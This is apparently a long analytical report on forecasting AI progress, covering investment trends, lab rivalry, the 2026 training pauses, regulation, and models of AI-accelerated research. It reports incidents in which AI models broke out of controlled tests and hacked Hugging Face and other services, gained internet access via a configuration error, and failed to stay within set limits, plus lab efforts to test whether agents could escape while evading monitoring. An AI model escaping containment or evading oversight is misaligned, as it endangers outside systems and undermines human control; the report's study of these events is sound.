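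Today's chips may steer research towards neural networks and away from methods that they run badly. Hooker estimated that designing a new generation of chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million, which few companies will pay for an unproven idea. Such an idea then scores poorly on existing hardware, which makes it harder to fund. Nobody knows how many good methods researchers have passed over in this way, because nobody ran the experiments that would show it.

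The concentration of AI funding on one approach probably makes near-term progress easier to forecast, because most laboratories are improving similar systems with similar chips. It also makes a shared failure more likely. If the current approach stopped improving, the alternatives would start with little money, few experienced researchers and hardware designed for something else.

### Can investment keep growing?

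The main reason for doubt is that spending has been growing much faster than the income that funds it. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses had grown about 23%. It calculated that if both trends continued, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

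The forecast was correct. The four companies in the table had a combined free cash flow of about −$26 billion that quarter, and Oracle was already spending more than it took in. Over the first nine months of the year, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four spent $496.7 billion of the $498 billion their businesses generated. A year earlier, they had spent less than two-thirds of what their businesses generated. The forecast looked only a couple of quarters ahead, but the combined effect of the two trends was easier to predict than any research result.

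The companies now need outside money. By June 2026, five of them had raised $255 billion that year by selling shares and bonds, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). At the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion of market value after publishing their results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) says that slowing growth in Google's search business contributed to the fall, so it was not only a reaction to AI spending. The article also says that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year and that the company could not meet demand for its data centres.

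Good evidence suggests that lenders are still willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had announced the plan when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders put up $34.5 billion for the chips alone. Broadcom, which benefits from the chip sales, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders without this promise supplied the other $4.5 billion at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected share. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

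That conclusion seems right for the next year or two, but it is based on one unusually successful borrower. The guarantees also tie suppliers to their customers. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose sales while having to cover Anthropic's debts.

Fourfold yearly growth is harder to defend over several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling, total capital spending would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend up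 to $1.16 trillion in 2027, less than double their plans for 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy. You and Bye make a similar argument based on revenue. If the leading laboratories' revenue kept tripling, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either that growth slows before then or AI changes the economy dramatically. A forecast of fast progress into the 2030s that relies on today's rate of investment therefore implies extraordinary economic growth.

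## How do rivalry, public opinion and governments change the pace?

Money limits how much research AI companies can do, but they still choose how fast to do it. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, although it had the chips, staff and money to continue. Rivalry usually leads companies to move faster, while accidents, public opinion and law sometimes lead them to slow down.

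### Why laboratories rarely slow down alone

Suppose two rival laboratories would each be better off if both slowed down. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome to one laboratory.

| The laboratory's choice | Rival keeps its pace | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its pace | 2 | 4 |
| Slow down | 1 | 3 |

If both laboratories slow down, each gets 3. But each gains 1 by keeping its pace, whatever its rival does, so both keep going and each gets 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 1.5 for keeping the pace would change the top row to 0.5 and 2.5, making slowing down the better choice in both columns. A law could impose that penalty, or it could come from a danger to the laboratory itself, such as its own models breaking into other companies' systems.

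Secrecy makes it harder for laboratories to reach agreements. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. When leads are short, a laboratory that slows down alone can lose its position. The AI Futures Project estimated the gap among the top American companies at zero to two months. If time horizons double every 131 days, a laboratory that stopped improving for six weeks would end up with a horizon that an equal rival had exceeded by 25%.

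Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-documented case. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. By October 2024, it had added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, because its restraint would then do little to reduce the risk. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* report. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. With leads of two months or less, it would rarely meet that condition.

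Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that his company adds to the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a successful company can spread good safety practices, because recruits and customers start asking its rivals for them. He thinks the leading company can do this best, but says that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

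Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The proposal may still be right, but rivals have reason to suspect that a general slowdown would protect the leader's position, so they are less likely to agree to one.

Rivalry between governments also affects the pace of AI development. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports his argument that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zvi thinks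 the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Even if he is right, a government's choice depends on how large it believes the lead to be, and each side can only estimate the other's progress.

### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

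Laboratories paused in 2026 after their own models breached outside systems. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

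OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on work that could execute code. It also says that meeting stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its main safety document.

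These are the main pauses of the year:

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
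| Anthropic | The start of its next main training run | At least six weeks, announced 30 November |

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, linking to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. He argued for slowing down on the grounds that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He asked for outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

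Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the Anthropic CEO's call to slow down. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026), Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. In Alberto's account, President Donald Trump refused to slow AI at all and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

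In another incident later that month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training again and had teams of agents try to escape from its closed research environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found flaws, which OpenAI then fixed, and that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) adds that OpenAI had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitoring.

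OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Companies could still slow down, as OpenAI did, but Trump's refusal to slow AI left that decision to them.

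The companies went further on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed its next main training run and paused the general release of new leading models. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argued that shared standards are needed to avoid putting cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* (2026).

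The leading developers would still have to work out the details of an agreement to pace AI, and according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* (2026), they are unlikely to all agree easily. OpenAI wants to base its thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and so is only a loose guide to its abilities. Companies have also only partly kept the easier promise to give evaluators access. Zvi reports that evaluators are getting useful access at the laboratories but not the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

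### How much time did the pauses cost?

The first and fourth pauses in the table add up to 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress on those days, its models' time horizon would have ended up 12% shorter, assuming horizons double every 131 days. The actual loss was probably less, because smaller-scale training and other research continued during the first pause. The forecast depends far more on which of METR's doubling times is used. After one year, a doubling time of 89 days gives a horizon 2.5 times as long as a doubling time of 131 days.

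A waiting period has a larger effect when progress is faster. Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days to build the next. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 104 days and cuts the number of generations per year by 13%. If AI research shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would halve the number. Even if a new generation took no time to build, there could be only 26 in a year. Amodei's rule would change a forecast of steady progress very little but could considerably change a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself.

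Withholding a finished model from the public protects people from a dangerous product but does not slow the research that produced it. It may even speed up work on the next model, because chips that would have served customers become available for experiments. Forecasters who count public releases could mistake fewer releases for a slowdown in research.

### Law, chips and electricity

Government restraints usually take effect more slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. At METR's long-run rate, AI time horizons would have doubled about six times during that period.

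Governments can also change when a law applies. The Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mostly concern how companies use AI, so the delay probably had little effect on the pace of research.

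American states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they may train models. Zvi adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for this law while keeping another as its real policy. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to use the federal budget bill to block state AI laws for years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further. Two of his five principles for it would directly affect the pace of AI progress, by limiting the speed of AI that improves itself and by pacing the most advanced models. The other three concern risk reports, testing and evaluators. Bengio and colleagues noted early in 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although 12 companies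 had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

Export controls slow one country's research to protect another's lead. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Amodei thinks tighter controls would let American companies slow down with less fear of China overtaking them, and Zvi lists three bills he supports for this purpose. But the controls give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, so they may slow its research less in ten years than in two. They are also easy to reverse. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it said it would grant the licences.

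Limits on electricity connections can slow data centre construction in particular regions. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many developers built across the border in Malaysia instead. Ireland's grid operator indicated in the early 2020s that it did not expect to connect new data centres around Dublin until about 2028. Such limits move construction elsewhere more than they stop it, but they could slow the growth of computing power if many regions adopted them at once.

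### Does fast progress restrain itself?

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, the policy writer Leicht argues that such brakes become stronger as AI improves faster. "Homeostatic" means self-regulating, as when a body keeps a steady temperature. Leicht gives three reasons why very fast progress might slow itself.

First, companies that grow quickly must hire for sales, reliability, law and management, and a large product business tends to innovate less than a small research group. Leicht does not expect small rivals to take over, since the leaders have secured most of the scarce chips. He considers this effect of growth the weakest of his three, and events in 2026 give it little support. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue more than tripled between January and August, without an obvious drop in the pace of their research. Growth may have strained the companies in another way, since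 badly configured systems contributed to incidents at both, which led to pauses.

Second, companies decide years in advance how much computing power will exist, so customers and researchers compete for a fixed supply. By Leicht's rough estimate, an agent that can work for twice as long and is used twice as much needs four times the compute. Even if efficiency improves threefold in a year, the requirement rises by a third. He adds that the most valuable uses need the best models, where efficiency gains arrive last.

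This seems right in the short run. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for customers and 60 for research. If demand doubles before new chips arrive, research gets only 20. But customers also pay for more chips. If the laboratory's supply grows to 250 units the next year and demand doubles again, customers use 160 and research gets 90, more than the original 60. Leicht's second effect can therefore delay research without reducing it permanently. The delay lasts longer if demand keeps growing faster than the supply of chips.

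Leicht's third reason is public backlash. He argues that people adapt to slow change but resist sudden change. He contrasts weaving, whose sudden mechanisation provoked violent uprisings, with farming, which mechanised slowly enough for workers to move to other jobs. He thought it extremely likely that American politicians, including the Trump administration, would crack down if AI disrupted work quickly.

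The evidence for this is mixed so far. Public concern rose less than forecasters expected in 2025, though the measure was narrow, and the administration has refused to slow AI. But mass job losses, the trigger Leicht had in mind, had not happened by then, so his prediction remains largely untested. He also expected other politicians to take up regulation if the president did not, and the state laws would fit that. The 2026 pauses came mostly from security failures and companies' own fears rather than from workers' anger.

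The main objection to the third step is that a government racing another state may ignore the public. Leicht answers that governments would also want to use powerful AI widely, especially in their armed forces, and so would divert compute from research just as companies do. This answer supports his second step more than his third. A government could still give researchers priority for a year or two if it thought a decisive lead was close.

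Leicht acknowledges that AI-driven research could break this pattern. He doubted that a shortage of engineers was holding research back, and expected that faster AI research would still need more compute. Amodei's claim that AI has sped up its own development since the summer is evidence against this, though Amodei's company sells AI. But the speed-up also led Amodei to ask for a speed limit, the kind of reaction Leicht predicted.

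Leicht compares his effect to Amontons' first law, that friction is proportional to load. Proportional friction would slow progress but not hold it at a fixed speed, because if friction always takes away a fifth of the push, doubling the push still doubles what is left. For progress to regulate itself, friction would have to grow faster than the forces behind progress, and the short pauses of 2026 don't show that it does.

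### Which events could a forecaster have foreseen?

Forecasters could predict some of these brakes but not when they would come. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, for example, included the American chip controls but placed them too late. A forecaster could also have expected a laboratory's agents to break out of a test at some point, since models were getting better at hacking and laboratories were testing that ability. If an incident serious enough to cause a pause had a 5% chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one in a year would be 46%, though it would be unlikely in any given month.

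Anthropic's retreat from its promise was easier to anticipate, because the 2024 version of its policy already contained the reasoning for the retreat and competition had intensified. Trump's refusal to slow AI was also unsurprising, since he had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. The support that Altman and Musk gave Amodei would have been much harder to predict, because rivals have good reasons to distrust one another.

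Once the pauses began, their length became easier to forecast than their timing. By November, a forecaster using the earlier pauses as a base rate would have expected a new one to last weeks rather than years. The dates when laws take effect and data centres open are public well in advance, though both often slip.

Frequent short pauses may delay progress less than a rare long one. If 30-day pauses happen 0.6 times a year on average, they delay progress by 18 days a year. A 5% yearly chance of a two-year government halt adds an average delay of about 36 days a year, twice as much, but there is no past case to check the 5% against.

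## Does progress become easier to forecast when AI does the research?

Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule would matter most if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, and they already do part of that work. AI's role in research makes progress easier to forecast in one way and harder in another. Cheaper experiments let a laboratory run more of them, so luck has less effect on the overall result. But if better AI helps to produce better AI, a small error in estimating the strength of that effect grows with every generation.

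### More experiments, less luck

Trying a small idea has become much cheaper. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste, a run directed by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, and a run directed by a human expert cost $9,123. A laboratory with a fixed budget could therefore run about 32 times as many such projects. If each has a 10% chance of success, 100 projects a year will yield 10 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, or 30% of the average. With 3,200 projects, the average is 320 and the standard deviation is 17, or about 5%.

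The saving is this large only where people are the main expense. The chip time in one of these runs costs at most $100. If an experiment needs $1 million of computation, saving $9,000 of an expert's time cuts its cost by less than 1%. Laboratories will still run few of the largest experiments, so luck will matter as much in those experiments as it does now.

The projects may also be less independent than before, because one model proposing thousands of experiments may produce many variations on the same few ideas.

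### When does the loop sustain itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this does not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They ask instead when AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems make progress speed up even if the number of researchers, the amount of compute and every other outside input stay fixed. Their condition for this is

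r × u × c > 1

The first term, r, is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so r is 1.

The second term, u, is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a model scoring one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nobody has measured it directly.

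The third, c, is the number of index points that developers gain when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold. The estimate is 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. This estimate comes from data on training compute and assumes that better algorithms help a model as much as an equivalent amount of extra compute.

With r = 1 and c = 6.5, the product exceeds 1 when u is above 0.154, or roughly 15% more research effort per index point. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 4.5 points, which doubles research effort, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If u is 0.09, effort rises only 1.5-fold and the next doubling takes a third longer. If u is 0.20, effort rises 2.5-fold and the next doubling takes about a fifth less time.

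The table below continues this arithmetic. It assumes that the first doubling takes eight months, which is roughly the pace if algorithms triple in efficiency each year. It also assumes that existing algorithms affect the next absolute gain only by making AI better, and that no ceiling limits the gains.

| Extra research effort per index point (u) | Strength of the loop (r × u × c) | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
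|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.59 | 34 years | about 630 years |
| 0.14 | 0.9 | 9.3 years | 28 years |
| 0.154 | 1.0 | 6.7 years | 13 years |
| 0.17 | 1.1 | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.20 | 1.3 | 3.1 years | 3.5 years |

A forecaster who could not tell whether u was 0.14 or 0.17 would not know whether a millionfold gain would take 28 years or 7.5. Surveys of how much AI helps researchers are nowhere near precise enough to distinguish those values. If u were far below the threshold, an error of the same size would matter much less, because most of the growth would come from people and chips, whose numbers are easier to project.

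Taken literally, the math of a loop stronger than 1 implies infinite progress within a finite time. Genewein and colleagues point out that in real systems some friction slows growth long before that, so growth follows an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when this would happen in automated AI research. They warn that with such growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", so a median date may not help much with decisions.

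### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. Their estimate of u begins with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points higher. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported working four times as fast with Claude, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in engineers' speed produces a smaller gain in research effort, since labour is only one of its inputs. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain in engineers' speed over the same 16 points.

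That is somewhat reassuring about the recent past, but 9% is an average over more than a year. If most of the gain came in the last few months, the current figure is higher than 9%.

The result also depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and the threshold changes with them if research effort still triples each year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Threshold for u |
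|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With tenfold progress, the 9% estimate would already be above the threshold. This doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Laboratories could settle much of this by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

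Jaffe and Sherburn add a further channel. In the original estimate, better AI helps by doing more research work for each unit of compute spent on running it. Better research taste would also extract more from each unit of compute spent on experiments. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier in their test has doubled with every 4.6 index points, which is about 15% per point. In this version,

u = γ × (share of spending on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share on experiments that AI directs)

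where γ measures how many extra copies of an AI researcher a one-point improvement is worth. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, or about 15% to 30% more copies.

If a laboratory has no human researchers and spends 90% of its budget on experiments, a γ of 0.21 gives u = 0.021 + 0.136 = 0.157, just above the threshold. If a third of the budget goes to people, half to experiments and a sixth to AI researchers, u is 0.05 + 0.076 = 0.126 even with γ at 0.3, which is below the threshold. The second case is probably closer to today's laboratories, since one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. On these numbers, the loop would become self-sustaining only after people had left most of the research to AI.

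### Changing one number in a forecasting model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the same loop in more detail and uses it to forecast dates. In its first stage, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, and human researchers become unnecessary. In the last, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, which the project defines as exceeding the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

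What happens in the last stage depends largely on how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments compared with how quickly ideas become harder to find as research advances. If this skill, called taste, improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even with no extra compute and no better coding. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. It occurred in 38% of simulations with the parameters that Eli Lifland chose in December 2025. In his median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

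Jaffe and Sherburn began with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, under which taste doubles about every 8 index points, and replaced that figure with their own 4.6. They ran 10,000 simulations:

| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With the research-taste estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | mid-2030 (2030.5) | late 2028 (2028.9) |
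| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", with good reason. The calculation assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue through superintelligence, and that unmeasured skills, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the measured ones. It also assumes that taste improves as fast on a leading laboratory's experiments, which are large, run in parallel and often lack a clear score, as it did on tasks that need one chip.

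The 95% interval for their estimate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 index points per doubling, so it includes the figure Kokotajlo was already using. Using the slow end of that range would not raise the estimated chance of a taste-only singularity.

The forecasters themselves reacted much more cautiously to preliminary results from the same test. According to a mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Lifland raised his parameter for how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and Kokotajlo left his at 3, which was already higher. Their caution seems justified, given how few tasks the test has.

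Other modelling choices matter as much as this one. When the project rebuilt its model in 2025, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. About two of the five years came from reducing the speed-up that AI gives to research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Another year came from including the compute that experiments need. Kokotajlo wrote that disputes over how to model the last stage mattered more than evidence about any one parameter.

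A forecaster must also decide whether time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate or ever faster. Kokotajlo expects ever-faster doubling, and calculated in December 2025 that a steady rate would delay the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. The argument for ever-faster doubling is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so its horizon must become infinite. A reader of the AI Futures Project objected that a horizon of about ten years would already exceed what one engineer does in a career, so an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon. This is a strong objection to defining superhuman AI by an infinite horizon, but it does not show how the trend will continue.

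In the mid-2026 update, the project tried to rely less on time horizons by also using AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, to project when coding would be automated. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, though the project acknowledged that its members might have chosen their parameters to fit views they already held.

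In the uplift method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up corresponds to full automation. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speed-up is 1.2 instead of 2, it takes 33 months. If it is 2 but the gain doubles every 3.5 months, it takes 15 months. All these estimates also assume that nobody slows the technology down, because the project's forecasts are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

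### What the laboratories measure

The laboratories have the best data on how much AI speeds up their research, but publish only some of it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

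The share of research work that Claude leads is not enough to work out how much faster research goes. Suppose that work used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. The same research would then take 74% as long, so it would go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude may also speed up the other 74% or do work that nobody would have done. It could be lower if experiments have to wait for chips.

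Cunningham and colleagues collect other measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

These figures are smaller the more directly they measure results. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models are rising only 1.9 times as fast as before, which does not establish that the pace has doubled, let alone that a doubling will last. An eightfold rise in code is compatible with this if much of the extra code has little value, or if code was not what limited progress.

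### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a dramatic acceleration was. They defined this as effective compute growing by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

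The groups then considered how their forecasts would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Both groups expected to learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, partly because many already expected such scores by 2027. The forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

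These medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by orders of magnitude. METR also found signs that participants interpreted the question differently. The experts all had experience forecasting AI trends, so they were not typical AI researchers.

The threefold acceleration in the question is less remote than it sounds because the baseline is slower than the recent rate of progress. Epoch AI's index rose 8 points a year before April 2024. If its points track the logarithm of effective compute, as the AI Futures Model assumes, tripling that rate means 24 points a year, which is 1.6 times the recent rate. That pace would have to last two years, and the 8-point figure may not describe the whole period since 2018. But some of the acceleration happened before AI was doing much research, so reaching the threshold would not prove that AI research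 had caused it.

### What could weaken the loop

Compute is the most serious limit. Algorithms may need larger training runs to be of any use, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is a model's ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until developers get more compute. An army of AI researchers would then find better algorithms that nobody could yet use.

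The evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale supports a milder version of this. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their compute kept growing, which gave them little reason to look for others. Lifland similarly expects laboratories with abundant AI labour to turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Whether labour can replace experimental compute is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how far it can, which was inconclusive.

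The loop may also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, but a second tenfold reduction cuts the remaining cost by only about 8%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. AI could therefore improve faster at coding, mathematics and its own optimisation while its wider economic usefulness grows at the old pace. A forecaster who watched only benchmarks for checkable tasks would overestimate progress elsewhere.

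The 15% threshold leaves out the feedback loops that run through revenue, chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the one that runs through algorithms, so the total could pass the threshold even if the algorithmic part stayed below it. They expect the economic loops to be slower. Lifland's model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the automation of coding within three years, but he raised his own forecast to 60%, mainly because the model omits AI's effects on making chips and on the wider economy.

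Local opposition could slow the economic loop. Americans' objections led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

More data will not necessarily narrow the forecasts soon. In December 2025 Lifland's 80% interval for the automation of coding ran from mid-2027 to 2085. A member of the AI Futures Project said that another year of evidence should reduce the uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. If progress turned out slower than expected, automation would probably arrive in years when compute and the research workforce grow more slowly, so the same uncertainty about the remaining work would produce a much wider range of dates.

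## How can forecasters work with this much uncertainty?

Lifland's 80% interval for when coding would be automated covered nearly sixty years. Forecasters with ranges that wide can still be useful if they report the whole range, check it against a base rate, say what it depends on, and help people make plans that suit more than one date. These methods all have weaknesses, and publishing a forecast creates another problem because readers may act in ways that change the date.

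### Giving the whole range

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, wrote *Broad Timelines* (2026) for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that people should give a wide range of dates instead of choosing between early and late ones. He forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

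Ord's main argument is that well-informed people disagree so much about when AI milestones will arrive that anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must assume that most of the others are wrong. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time.

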